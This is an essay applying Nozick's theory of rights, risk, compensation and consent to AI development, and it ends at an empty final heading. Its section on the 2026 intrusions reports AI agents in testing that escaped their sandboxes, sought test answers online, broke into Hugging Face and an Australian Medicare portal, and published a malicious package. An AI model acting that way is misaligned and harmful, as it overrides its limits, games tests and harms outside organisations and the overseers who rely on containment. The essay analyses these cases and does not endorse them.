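# Risk, Prohibition and Compensation in Nozick's Theory, Applied to AI Development

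## Nozick's theory of rights and the risks of AI development

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) taught at Harvard from 1969 and wrote on knowledge, rationality and the theory of value, but he is best known for his work of political philosophy, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it he argued that individuals have strong rights, that these rights leave room for a minimal state, and that any larger state violates them. A minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he never replied to the book's many critics, so other people have had to repair the theory.

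Most readers know *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* for its attack on redistributive taxation. In an earlier chapter, Nozick considers when one person may expose another to a risk of harm, when others may stop him, and who then owes what to whom. He had vigilantes, epileptic drivers and factories in mind, but artificial intelligence raises the same problem on a larger scale. A developer (a company, group or person that trains or releases AI systems) exposes people to some risk of harm without their consent. A law that halts or licenses the developer's work threatens force against people who may never harm anyone. Nozick's theory gives rights to both the developer and the people exposed to the risk, which makes the case difficult for anyone who accepts his premises.

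### Rights as limits on action

Nozick's rights are natural, in that people hold them before any government or contract grants them, and negative, in that they limit what others may do to a person but do not entitle her to anyone's help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ordinary right of this sort has two parts, a liberty and a claim. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it, and a claim when other people have an enforceable duty not to interfere. A programmer is therefore at liberty to train a model on her own computers unless the training or its results trespass on somebody else's claims, and anyone who wants to stop her must identify such a trespass.

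Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the protection of rights. He rejects what he calls a utilitarianism of rights, in which the best act is whichever one leaves the fewest violations in the world. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, and a sheriff could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Under a utilitarianism of rights, he should do so, because one violation would prevent many. Under Nozick's view, the sheriff may not punish the man, even if the mob then violates the rights of many others.

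Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she herself benefits. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, but Nozick objects that no social being exists that makes the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit. There are only individuals, and using one of them for the sake of others helps only the others.

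Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if a gain to you does not cancel a loss to me, it takes a further step to show that anybody who imposes the loss on me for your sake wrongs me. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2011) argues in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that people's separateness is a good reason to give them rights of some kind, but that those rights might be strong without being nearly absolute. He suggests that it may be permissible to take a man's gun without asking in order to save ten innocent people from a murderer. In a footnote, Nozick himself asks whether one may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says that he hopes largely to avoid the question.

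AI makes it harder to avoid the question of whether side constraints have an exception for catastrophe. Side constraints rule out one familiar argument for releasing a dangerous system, that it will save more people than it kills. If the release violates the rights of the people it kills, saving others does not excuse it. The same constraints forbid a government from ruining one harmless developer to frighten ten reckless ones. An exception for catastrophe would weaken both conclusions. A government could invoke it to avert a disaster, and a developer could invoke it to bring forward a cure for a disease that kills millions.

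The theory also covers only part of morality. Vallentyne reads it as an account of the enforceable duties people owe one another. A developer might be greedy, vain or careless of the public good without violating anyone's rights, and the theory would then give no ground for forcing her to behave better.

### The line around each person

Nozick describes a person's rights as a line that encloses an area in moral space around her. Entering that area without her consent, for example by striking her, taking her car or breaking into her computer, is a boundary crossing. Her consent makes entry permissible, so a surgeon may cut her if she agrees to the operation.

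Nozick points out that an act may leave other people worse off and still give no ground for prohibition, because the question arises only when the act crosses somebody's boundary. A translator who loses her clients to a machine may suffer far more than a man whose car someone has scratched, but her clients were always free to stop buying, and nobody took anything that was hers. Unemployment from AI therefore falls outside the theory of risk, and many people will count that against the theory.

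Someone who crosses the line might be punished or might only have to pay compensation. According to Nozick, a system prohibits an act when it imposes a penalty for the act in addition to any compensation owed to the victims. A law that only makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause is therefore not a prohibition, but it becomes one if it adds a fine or a prison term.

Nozick distinguishes full compensation from market compensation. Full compensation makes the victim no worse off than she would have been if the other person had never acted. Market compensation is the price the two would have agreed on had they bargained beforehand, and it is usually higher. Suppose a company runs delivery robots across a farmer's field for a week without asking her. She would have accepted no less than $100, and the company would have paid up to $500. A payment of $100 compensates her fully.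 Market compensation is the amount they would have negotiated between those two figures, perhaps $300. If the law requires only $100, the company keeps the entire $400 gain from an exchange the farmer had no chance to negotiate. In Nozick's notation, a deal is possible whenever $n, the most the buyer would pay, is at least $m, the least the seller would take. He thinks no other method of finding the price between them is nearly as good as letting the two people negotiate.

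Nozick adds, tentatively, that the victim must take reasonable precautions. If the robots break a fence that the farmer could mend for $60, and she leaves the gap open until her cattle wander off, the company owes her for the fence but not for the cattle. A hospital that ignored a known hole in its software for a year before an AI-assisted break-in would be in a similar position. Nozick leaves other difficulties aside, such as whether compensation should return a victim whose situation was already getting worse to the position she was in before the harm or to the one she was heading toward.

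### Why a defence of the state needs a theory of risk

Nozick discusses risk as part of his argument for government. He begins with what John Locke called the state of nature, in which people have rights but no government enforces them. Each person may defend herself, punish those who wrong her and collect what they owe her. Locke argued that people who judge their own cases exaggerate their injuries and punish too harshly, that the other side retaliates, and that the weak cannot enforce their rights.

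Nozick asks how far people could solve these problems by voluntary agreement alone. Neighbours would band together for defence. Since nobody wants to be constantly on call for a paranoid member's quarrels, some people would sell protection as a business. Nozick calls these firms protective agencies. When clients of two agencies have a dispute, the agencies may fight until one wins, each may prevail near its own headquarters, or they may tire of fighting and agree on a common court. Any of these outcomes leaves a single agency or federation dominant in each territory. Protection differs from a good like a car, which still runs when the neighbours buy better ones, because a weak protector is of little use against the clients of a strong one.

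A dominant agency is not yet a state, because it appears to claim no monopoly over the use of force and it protects only those who pay. Nozick uses the term "ultraminimal state" for an organisation that has the monopoly but still protects only its customers. He has to show that an agency could acquire the monopoly, and then extend its protection to everyone, without violating anyone's rights.

The obstacle is a handful of people, whom Nozick calls independents, who join no agency and go on enforcing their own rights. An independent who believes that one of the agency's clients has robbed him will set out to punish the client, and he may be mistaken. The agency could let him go ahead and check afterwards whether the client was guilty, but by then the client may be dead. It could bar independents from its clients' land, but some could still strike from a distance. The agency therefore wants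 to stop him from acting until it has satisfied itself about the facts. The independent can protest that the client is guilty, that anyone may punish the guilty, and that it is not his fault if the agency does not know of the client's guilt. If he is right about the client, then on the premises so far the agency seems to be using force against a man who is violating nobody's rights.

So Nozick needs principles for acts that only might cross a boundary. He concludes that the agency may treat an independent who uses an unreliable method as it would treat anyone who does something risky. A man who determines guilt by consulting tea leaves endangers others even when he reaches the right verdict, just as a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger endangers him even when the chamber is empty.

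Nozick supports this with a principle about knowledge. If you know that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, you may not do it until you have ascertained, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. The principle suits punishment well, because locking a man up violates his rights unless he is guilty. How far it applies to AI is harder to judge. It would plausibly forbid a developer to release a system that she knows will kill people unless some untested safeguard works. If it applied to every act that might turn out badly, it would forbid driving to work, since no driver can establish in advance that she will hit nobody.

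Once the agency stops the independents from punishing its clients, the clients can wrong them with little to fear. Nozick therefore requires the agency to compensate the independents for this disadvantage. The cheapest way is to protect them against its own clients, charging them no more than they can pay without being disadvantaged. An agency that does this for everyone it restrains has become, in effect, a minimal state.

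Nozick argues that a protective agency has only the rights that its individual clients transfer to it, however many clients it has. On this view, a government may close an AI laboratory only if some endangered individual would have had the right to stop it himself, even if a large majority supports the closure.

An AI developer is in roughly the same position as Nozick's independent. The developer may be sincere and may never harm anybody, but outsiders often cannot check the tests she relies on. The comparison is imperfect because the independent intends to hurt a particular person, whereas the developer does not normally intend to hurt anyone.

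### Minimal state, anarchism and dislike of regulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick set out to defend a minimal state because of the economist Murray Rothbard, the leading champion of individualist anarchism, who attacked the state in the name of rights. Rothbard shared most of Nozick's premises. In Nozick's account of the anarchist's complaint, the state punishes private people for doing what its own officials do, and it forces some citizens to buy protection for others. The anarchist concludes that the state is immoral through and through, because either act would violate rights if a private citizen did it.

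Nozick and the anarchist disagree about whether force may be used against an independent, someone who has not joined the dominant protective agency. For the anarchist, force against a person who has wronged nobody is aggression, and closing a laboratory before it has done any harm seems to be aggression too. Nozick thinks such force can be legitimate if the danger is serious enough and those who impose the ban compensate the people it disadvantages. He and Rothbard also disagreed about blackmail. Rothbard thought it would be legal in a free society because it involves no violence, while Nozick would let the blackmailer charge only for what he gives up by staying silent.

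Everyday opposition to regulation differs from Nozick's. People who say that AI rules will slow innovation or hand the market to foreign rivals are making a claim about consequences, and better evidence could change their minds. Nozick's objection concerns the purpose of a rule. He holds that the state may not force some citizens to aid others or forbid people things for their own good. He would reject a law that kept adults away from AI companions to spare them loneliness, even if it were cheap and popular, but he might accept a costly law against exposing strangers to serious danger. He does consider costs and benefits in some cases, such as pollution, but there he wants the people who gain from an activity to compensate those who lose by it.

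### Three kinds of AI risk

The boundary crossings that might come from AI fall into three groups, which differ in who could lose, who could gain, and how many choices separate the developer from the harm.

Ordinary damage occurs when a system fails at the task its users set it. For example, a program may misread a patient's scan, a self-driving car may hit a cyclist, or an automated assistant may delete a firm's records. The patient, cyclist or firm bears the loss, while the developer and its customers get most of the gain. Patients in general also gain if the program misreads fewer scans than doctors did. The firm has a contract with the developer and the cyclist does not, so their complaints differ even where their losses are equal. A court can usually identify the victims and estimate their losses in money.

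Misuse is harm that a user does on purpose with a system's help. A user might have it write software to break into a bank, imitate a daughter's voice to defraud her father, or explain how to make a poison. The criminal picks the victims and keeps the proceeds. The developer also profits, mostly from honest customers, who benefit from a system with few restrictions. On Nozick's view, the criminal crosses the boundary. The developer has made the crossing easier, but a libertarian will ask why she should answer for another adult's choice.

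Loss of control covers systems that act outside their instructions in ways that people cannot readily stop. The harms range from an automated agent breaking into a stranger's computer during a permitted task to human extinction, on whose probability estimates differ enormously. Those at risk of extinction include infants, people who have never used an AI system, and citizens of countries that have no developers. If things go well, the gains go first to the developers' owners and staff, then to their customers, and perhaps in time to most of humanity through better medicine or cheaper goods, though few of these people have a contract that promises them a share. The developer and her own children face the danger too, which may be a reason to believe that she thinks it small. But on Nozick's account, her willingness to gamble with her own life permits crossing only her own boundary, so it does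 not amount to consent from the others.

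## Why paying compensation does not always make an act permissible

A developer who cannot get everyone's consent might offer to pay for whatever damage her systems do. If full compensation leaves a victim no worse off, the offer seems hard to refuse. Nozick asks why anyone should prohibit a boundary crossing when the person who commits it compensates the victims, and why anyone should permit a crossing to which the victim has not agreed beforehand (p. 59). His answers give reasons both for prohibiting such crossings and for permitting them, and he never finds an exact rule for which ones a person may commit and pay for afterwards.

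### Wrongdoers who escape

A system that permits an act if people pay compensation must still forbid doing the act and refusing to pay. Nozick sets aside simple refusal to pay by assuming that victims can easily collect what a known wrongdoer owes them. But some wrongdoers escape. If captured thieves only had to compensate their victims, theft would be worth the risk whenever capture was unlikely.

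Nozick compares the expected cost of a crossing with its expected gain (pp. 59–61). Let p be the probability that the authorities catch the wrongdoer, and G his gain from the act. If he escapes, which has probability 1 − p, he keeps G. If they catch him, he bears three costs. C is the compensation he owes the victim beyond giving back whatever he still has. D is the psychological, social and emotional cost to him of arrest and trial. E is the money the authorities spend on finding and trying him, which he must repay because his attempt to avoid payment made it necessary. Deterrence looks unlikely if

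p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose G is 10 and C, D and E add up to 40. If p is 0.1, the expected cost is 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the crossing is profitable. If p is 0.3, the expected cost rises to 12 and the expected gain falls to 7, so it is not. The expected cost and gain are equal at p = 0.2. Theft is therefore profitable if the police catch fewer than one thief in five, even though a captured thief loses four times what a successful one gains.

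Adding a punishment to these costs would help deter the wrongdoer, but perhaps not enough. On the retributive theory that Nozick considers, a wrongdoer deserves a punishment R equal to r × H, where H measures the harm and r, between 0 and 1, measures his responsibility for it. Since a wrongdoer usually gains about as much as his victim loses, R in this example would be about 10. At p = 0.1, that raises the expected cost only from 4 to 5. The punishment would have to be 50, five times what he deserves, for the expected cost to match the expected gain. People who think punishment exists to deter crime could raise it, but Nozick objects that "the least penalty that deters" means nothing until they say how much crime they want to deter.

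The inequality gives a reason to punish people who hide or refuse to pay, but not a developer who admits at once that her system caused the damage and pays for it in full.

### Who keeps the gain

Even the honest developer may have treated her victims unfairly. If she owes them only full compensation, she keeps the whole gain from the exchange, like the delivery company that paid the farmer $100 for a crossing worth $500 to it. A rule that permitted every boundary crossing on these terms would set the price of every such exchange at the lowest the victim would accept (pp. 63–65). Nozick admits that no one has an acceptable theory of the just price between that amount and the most the buyer would pay, but no one has given a reason why the buyer should get the whole gain either.

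Nozick also asks how a rule permitting any act whose victims are compensated would distribute goods. Anyone could seize a painting if he compensated its owner, and the next person could seize it from him on the same terms. Nozick questions why this middleman should receive anything. The owner's loss would also be hard to measure. If she knew that several people wanted the painting, she would value it at its market price, and a smaller payment would leave her worse off. A court would then have to work out what the market price would have been, in a society where people no longer had to buy things.

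In a footnote, Nozick rejects the view that market prices suit cases in which someone uses another person's property, while full compensation is enough for damage done as a side effect. He argues that places to dump unwanted effects are also resources with a price. A factory that fouls a neighbour's yard has used the yard for waste disposal. By the same reasoning, a developer whose faulty system spreads errors to a stranger's computers has used those computers to save the expense of containing the errors, although developers would welcome the distinction, since they rarely intend the harm their systems do.

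The objection from unfair prices shows only that full compensation is too little, and a court could award more. Nozick trusts only negotiation to find the right amount, but courts estimate market prices, and a rough estimate may be good enough for a scratched car. Taken alone, the objection seems to support generous awards better than it supports prison.

### Being used and being unable to plan

Nozick discusses at length the fear that some crossings spread among people who never suffer one, but he gives his other reasons in a single sentence (p. 71). Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and a person who crosses a boundary may be unable to pay. A system that permits crossings as long as compensation is paid also uses people as means, and people are worse off when they know that others may arbitrarily upset their plans.

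Suppose a stranger's AI agent shuts down a clinic's booking system for a day, and the stranger pays for every lost appointment. The clinic recovers the money, but the stranger still decided how its doctors would spend that day. If anyone may do this at any time provided they pay, the clinic cannot confidently promise its patients appointments. Paying for one shutdown does not compensate the clinic for this continuing uncertainty.

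The objection that people are being used is stronger in some cases than in others. Someone who takes your car to get to work uses you, or at least your property, for his own ends, but someone who skids into your car on the ice does not, because hitting it did him no good. Nozick avoids this difficulty by directing the objection at the system, which lets everyone use everyone else's belongings without consent as long as they pay compensation. He does not argue for the objection at any length, though, and a utilitarian could fairly ask what is wrong with being used by someone who leaves you no worse off.

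### When nobody could have asked

Despite these reasons, Nozick thinks that punishing every crossing without prior consent goes too far. If the law punished accidents, people could never be sure that good intentions would keep them out of prison, and many would think such punishment unfair. So he leaves accidents aside and considers people who know that their act will, or might well, cross a boundary.

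People who act without first asking the victim sometimes have a good reason. They may know who the victim will be but have no way to reach him, or know that the act will harm somebody but be unable to find out whom. In other cases asking is possible but extremely expensive. Nozick imagines a victim in a monastery under a vow of silence, and another who could only hear the question after a brain operation. He sees no point in a sharp line between impossible and very expensive, since it would hardly matter which word we used if finding the victim took the entire national income of the United States.

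Nozick concludes that a person may cross a boundary and pay afterwards only if prior consent was impossible or very costly to obtain. The crossing must also not be of a kind that causes general fear, and it must bring great benefits, since those are the only reason to allow it.

Nozick does not say how great the benefits must be. He rejects a rule an economist might propose, which would permit any unfeared crossing if asking beforehand costs more than compensating the victim afterwards. Suppose it would cost $300 to find and ask the victim and $299 to trace and pay him later. The rule would let a person enter his property without permission to save one dollar. Nozick objects even if the victim receives more than full compensation, because a marginal gain does not outweigh the unfairness of the price or the disruption of people's plans. But he admits that saying the benefits must be "great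 enough" helps little when no social mechanism exists to decide whether they are. Fear, the division of gains and the cost of asking narrow the range of possible answers, but he does not settle on one.

### The cost of asking eight billion people

A developer whose system endangers everyone can claim that this exception applies to her. Asking eight billion people for their consent would cost $8 billion at a dollar each, before she paid anyone for agreeing. Infants could not answer, and she usually cannot know in advance whom her system will harm.

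For small risks, the claim is convincing. A company with a fleet of delivery robots knows that one of them will eventually scratch a parked car, but it cannot know whose. Few people fear scratches, the company can pay for the repair, and finding every owner beforehand would cost many times more than the damage. It seems reasonable to let the robots run and make the company pay.

The claim that consent is too expensive to obtain is much weaker for a system that might kill a large number of people. Nozick's exception covers obstacles other than the victim's refusal, and among eight billion people, some would certainly refuse. A developer could cheaply estimate how many by surveying a few thousand people. If a large share said no, she could no longer blame the expense of asking. She might reply that, on these terms, a single stubborn person could stop a railway. That is a fair objection to requiring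 unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that consent is too expensive to obtain.

The cost of asking for consent rises with the number of people endangered, so if that cost were enough to excuse a crossing, endangering a continent would be easier to justify than endangering a village. Nozick avoids this absurd result only because his other reasons for prohibiting crossings still apply, and most of them also grow stronger as more people are endangered. A danger to a continent frightens more people and upsets more plans. It may also kill people and do more damage than any company could pay for. The developer's unfair gain grows too. If each of eight billion people would have charged ten dollars to accept the risk, and the harm never happens, she has saved $80 billion by not asking.

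### The AI intrusions of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one) entered the computers of outside organisations while their developers were testing or training them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the best-known case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well unreleased models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, without many of the safeguards it uses with customers. By July 8, agents had found a way onto the internet through a service that supplied the sandboxes with software. They looked online for answers to the test, and from July 10 they used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

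Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. One model broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

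In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November, the agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another agency, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

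OpenAI and Anthropic did not choose any of these targets, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the Australian breaches accidental. But Nozick's category of deliberate risk includes people who know that their act might well cross someone's boundary, even if they don't know whose. The warning signs in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) therefore matter. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet against the rules in late May. On July 5, after the agents' activity brought down the software service, the security team opened an investigation, closed a known hole and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

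OpenAI can say in its defence that it had tested the sandbox, that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that the people who dealt with the July incident did not know how the agents had been communicating. Nozick writes as if one person both knows the risk and takes it, whereas in a large company one team may know and another may act. But if that excused the company, every developer would have a reason to keep its teams from talking to each other. The escapes in May were perhaps accidents, but the intrusion at Hugging Face is much harder to describe that way, because OpenAI had restarted tests of its agents' hacking skills without turning on monitors that, it later found, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

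Anthropic's case is closer to an accident, since neither it nor the testing firm knew that the connection was open. Anthropic concedes that either could have checked the connection or watched the tests as they ran. That is ordinary negligence, which Nozick says little about. He discusses people who could not have known of a risk and people who knew of it, but most damage from AI may come from people who could have known and failed to check.

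The developers could also correctly argue that nobody could have asked the victims, because nobody knew who they would be. This satisfies Nozick's condition about consent, but he allows such crossings only for the sake of their benefits, and these had none. The agents' work at Hugging Face did not even improve their test scores. The tests may have been valuable, but they did not require anyone to enter Hugging Face's servers.

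The deterrence inequality needs some adjustment here, because OpenAI was deciding how much to spend on containing its agents, not whether to commit a burglary. G is therefore what it saved by spending less. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives some idea of the amount, reporting that OpenAI expected its new controls to add 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts told Fortune that the investigation had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. This cost resembles Nozick's E, except that OpenAI incurred it by investigating itself.

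A victim seems unlikely to detect such an intrusion and trace it without the developer's help. Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had documented that breach by August 12 but did not send the email until September 10. If developers had to pay only when somebody traced the damage to them, silence would often be cheaper. Nozick suggests penalties for people who fail to identify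 themselves. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

The victims received help and apologies, but none of the published accounts mentions a payment. Anthropic said it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage. OpenAI apologised to Australia and offered Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, a briefing and supporting evidence. It also helped Hugging Face and took part in a forensic investigation, as eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for a public record of everything the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power to help the company's users build defences. By late July OpenAI had not agreed to either request.

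Full compensation would restore Hugging Face to the position it would have been in without the attack, probably for much less than $100 million. Market compensation would be whatever Hugging Face would have charged beforehand to let unreleased models attack it. Companies do hire people to attack their systems, so it makes sense to ask what that price would have been, and it might have been high. But we can't learn it from a demand made after the attack, because by then Hugging Face could no longer refuse.

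Under Nozick's theory, OpenAI owes Hugging Face the same compensation whether an engineer made a mistake or a machine escaped on its own, because Hugging Face's losses are the same. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* instead suggests that OpenAI owes an apology in the first case and a fund in the second. An honest mistake might spare OpenAI a punishment, but it would still owe the compensation.

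In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue blamed engineers' mistakes but insisted that cyberattacks by agents must stay illegal, or everyone would face them all the time. Nozick gives a similar reason for not letting people buy the right to cross boundaries. Some plaintiffs have asked for more than money. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit, which OpenAI called meritless, over the Hugging Face attack. In November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported a suit in California over the same incident. A court order against further intrusions, with penalties for disobedience, would be a prohibition in Nozick's sense. Since these intrusions were avoidable and brought no benefit, his reasons for allowing some crossings would not count against such an order.

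## Consent, tacit consent and accepting AI's benefits

A developer who had the consent of everyone she endangered would not need to argue about costs or accidents. Nozick writes that voluntary consent "opens the border for crossings" (p. 58). Locke held that people cannot permit others to kill them, because they have no right to kill themselves. Nozick thinks a person may let others do anything to her, unless she has an obligation to a third party to refuse. On his view, people could license even a deadly experiment with AI, provided everyone in danger agreed.

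No developer has that agreement, and obtaining it would be enormously expensive. A developer might still claim that people have consented less formally. Consent is express when a person says or signs something that gives it, and tacit when a person gives it through silence or other conduct. Philosophers also discuss hypothetical consent, which a person has not given but would have given if asked.

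### Accepting the terms of service

A. John Simmons (1979) writes in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that a person who consents gives somebody else a right to act where normally only she may act, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. She must consent intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily.

A user who accepts a chatbot's terms of service comes closer to consenting to its risks than anyone else affected by AI. If she knows that the program makes mistakes and relies on its tax advice anyway, she has little to complain about when the advice is wrong. Most people do not read such terms. It seems fair to hold them to whatever they would expect the terms to say, but few would expect to find that they had accepted a chance of being killed.

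Even a user who reads every word of a developer's terms agrees only to the risks of the product she is using. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models, and no customer had agreed to any terms covering those. A user also cannot consent for other people, and if a billion people accepted a developer's terms, seven billion others would not have.

### Staying silent

Locke had a similar problem with governments, since few citizens have ever expressly agreed to obey one. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, he answered that anyone who enjoys part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or merely travels on the highway. Simmons objects that if living in a country shows consent, every government has the consent of all its residents, however badly it treats them.

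In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume also attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Saying that the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who live with the risk of losing control of AI have even less choice than the peasant, who might have saved up and emigrated, because they cannot escape the risk by moving.

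The philosopher Harry Beran tries to save consent theory by giving people a real choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that Beran wants states to ask their members openly whether they will obey the law. Those who refuse could emigrate, form a new state, or live in a territory set aside for dissenters. A country could perhaps set aside a district without delivery robots or AI doctors, but it could not protect that district from an AI system that nobody controls.

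Simmons thinks that silence sometimes amounts to consent. If the chairman of a company's board proposes moving a meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed to the change. Their silence counts because they know that he is asking for their consent, how to object, and by when. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm the objector. If the chairman accepted objections only from members who cut off an arm, he could not treat silence as consent.

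A citizen who says nothing about AI meets few of these conditions. She can object easily and safely, by writing to a newspaper or signing a petition. But no developer has put a proposal to her, and there has been no set period for objections. She may be silent because she has never heard of the danger or assumes that nobody will listen. A board member's silence is evidence of consent partly because the chairman would have had to deal with an objection.

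Matej Cíbik's *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (2022) defends a broader notion of tacit consent, on which the absence of active dissent is enough. Cíbik is writing about governments, and it is not obvious that the same standard applies to a private company. Even if it does, people who have protested against the company's work would not count as consenting. Nozick, by contrast, remarks in a satirical tale near the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on" (p. 287).

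### People who never use AI

A herder who has never used a computer has not accepted any terms, and his silence is not tacit consent if he has not heard of AI. A developer could claim only that the herder would agree if he understood how AI might improve his children's health.

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger may assume that he would want to live, because she cannot ask him, is acting for his sake, and has no reason to think he would refuse. The developer could ask the herder, or at least some people like him, and stands to gain a great deal if the answer is yes. The philosopher Jean Hampton similarly criticizes political theories that rely on hypothetical consent for implying a "Platonic" view of authority. In Plato's *Republic*, philosophers rule because they are wise and good, whether or not anyone has agreed. A developer who decides on the herder's behalf what he would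 accept claims a similar authority.

David Estlund offers a stronger argument. Most theorists hold that consent has no force if it is wrong to give it, as when a person agrees to become a slave. Estlund argues that, by symmetry, a refusal has no force if it is wrong to refuse. His subject is political authority, but an AI developer could use the same reasoning. She could argue that if AI would cure diseases that kill millions, it is wrong to refuse a small risk to save them, so developers may ignore the refusal.

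The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether consent plays any part when refusing it would be wrong, since the duty may come directly from whatever makes refusal wrong. Nozick's rights would also block the argument, because they hold even when refusing consent is wrong. A man may be selfish to refuse his dying brother a kidney, but the surgeon still may not take it.

### Hart's principle and the public-address system

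People who have not consented to a scheme may still owe something to its participants because they have gained from it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed such a principle in 1955, and John Rawls later adopted it. Nozick calls it the principle of fairness (p. 90). Under this principle, when people cooperate in a just and mutually advantageous venture and follow rules that restrict their liberty, they have a right to similar restraint from others who have benefited from their restraint.

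Nozick has a particular reason to resist this. If people could acquire rights over an outsider merely by benefiting him, a group could have rights that none of its members had before joining, and a state could be justified without his consent.

Nozick imagines that some of your neighbours find a public-address system and start a programme of entertainment (pp. 93–95). They post a list that assigns each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, one day on which to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. For 138 days other people do their part, and you sometimes open your window to listen. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take your turn when your day comes. You may have enjoyed the broadcasts and still prefer a free day to a year of them.

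One could amend the principle to bind only people whose benefits outweigh the burden of doing their share. Nozick thinks this is not enough. Your benefits might barely outweigh your burden while your neighbours love every broadcast, and it is unclear why you should then do as much as they do. Or you might want them to broadcast something else, and taking your turn would make the current programme harder to change.

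His other example is about enforcing payment. You may not give somebody a book and then seize money from him to pay for it, even if he has nothing better to spend it on. Your claim to payment is no stronger if you throw books into people's houses for exercise. Nozick concludes that nobody can give people benefits they have not asked for and then demand payment.

### Accepting benefits and merely receiving them

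Simmons replies that Nozick's examples do not count against the principle of fairness. The man with the open window is a bystander whose neighbours have built a scheme around him. On Simmons's reading, Hart and Rawls meant the principle to bind only people who accept a scheme's benefits, not everyone who receives them.

Simmons uses the example of a well to show the difference between consenting to a scheme and accepting its benefits. A neighbourhood with polluted water votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it, refuses to contribute, and says he wants nothing to do with it. After his neighbours have dug and paid for the well, he takes water home from it every night. Jones has plainly not consented, and Simmons adds that he could shout that he doesn't consent while filling his bucket. Yet he is a free rider and owes his neighbours a share of the work, so fairness can create an obligation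 without consent.

Simmons also distinguishes "readily available" benefits, like the water, from "open" benefits, which people cannot avoid without changing how they live. Police patrols and clean streets are open benefits. A person can accept an open benefit only if she takes it willingly, knows that other people's cooperation provides it, and doesn't think its burdens outweigh its value. Few people who enjoy open benefits meet these conditions.

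Richard Arneson and George Klosko deny that acceptance is necessary. Arneson applies the principle of fairness to goods from which nobody can be excluded. If someone objects that a free rider harms no one, a defender of this version can reply that his neighbours must pay more when he pays nothing. As Klosko explains in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, if only those who accepted benefits owed anything for them, people who did not want the benefits would owe nothing, and the principle could not explain why citizens in general should obey the law. He holds that a person can owe a fair share for goods she has merely received if they are worth her effort, can be presumed to benefit her because a satisfactory life requires them, and come from a scheme that distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. National defence might meet these conditions, but neighbourhood broadcasts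 would not.

Simmons answers that Klosko is really relying on a natural duty to help supply essential goods, so fairness explains little of the obligation. That may be right, but it is not enough for Klosko's opponents, because people who receive something vital may owe a contribution under either principle.

### What a user of AI owes

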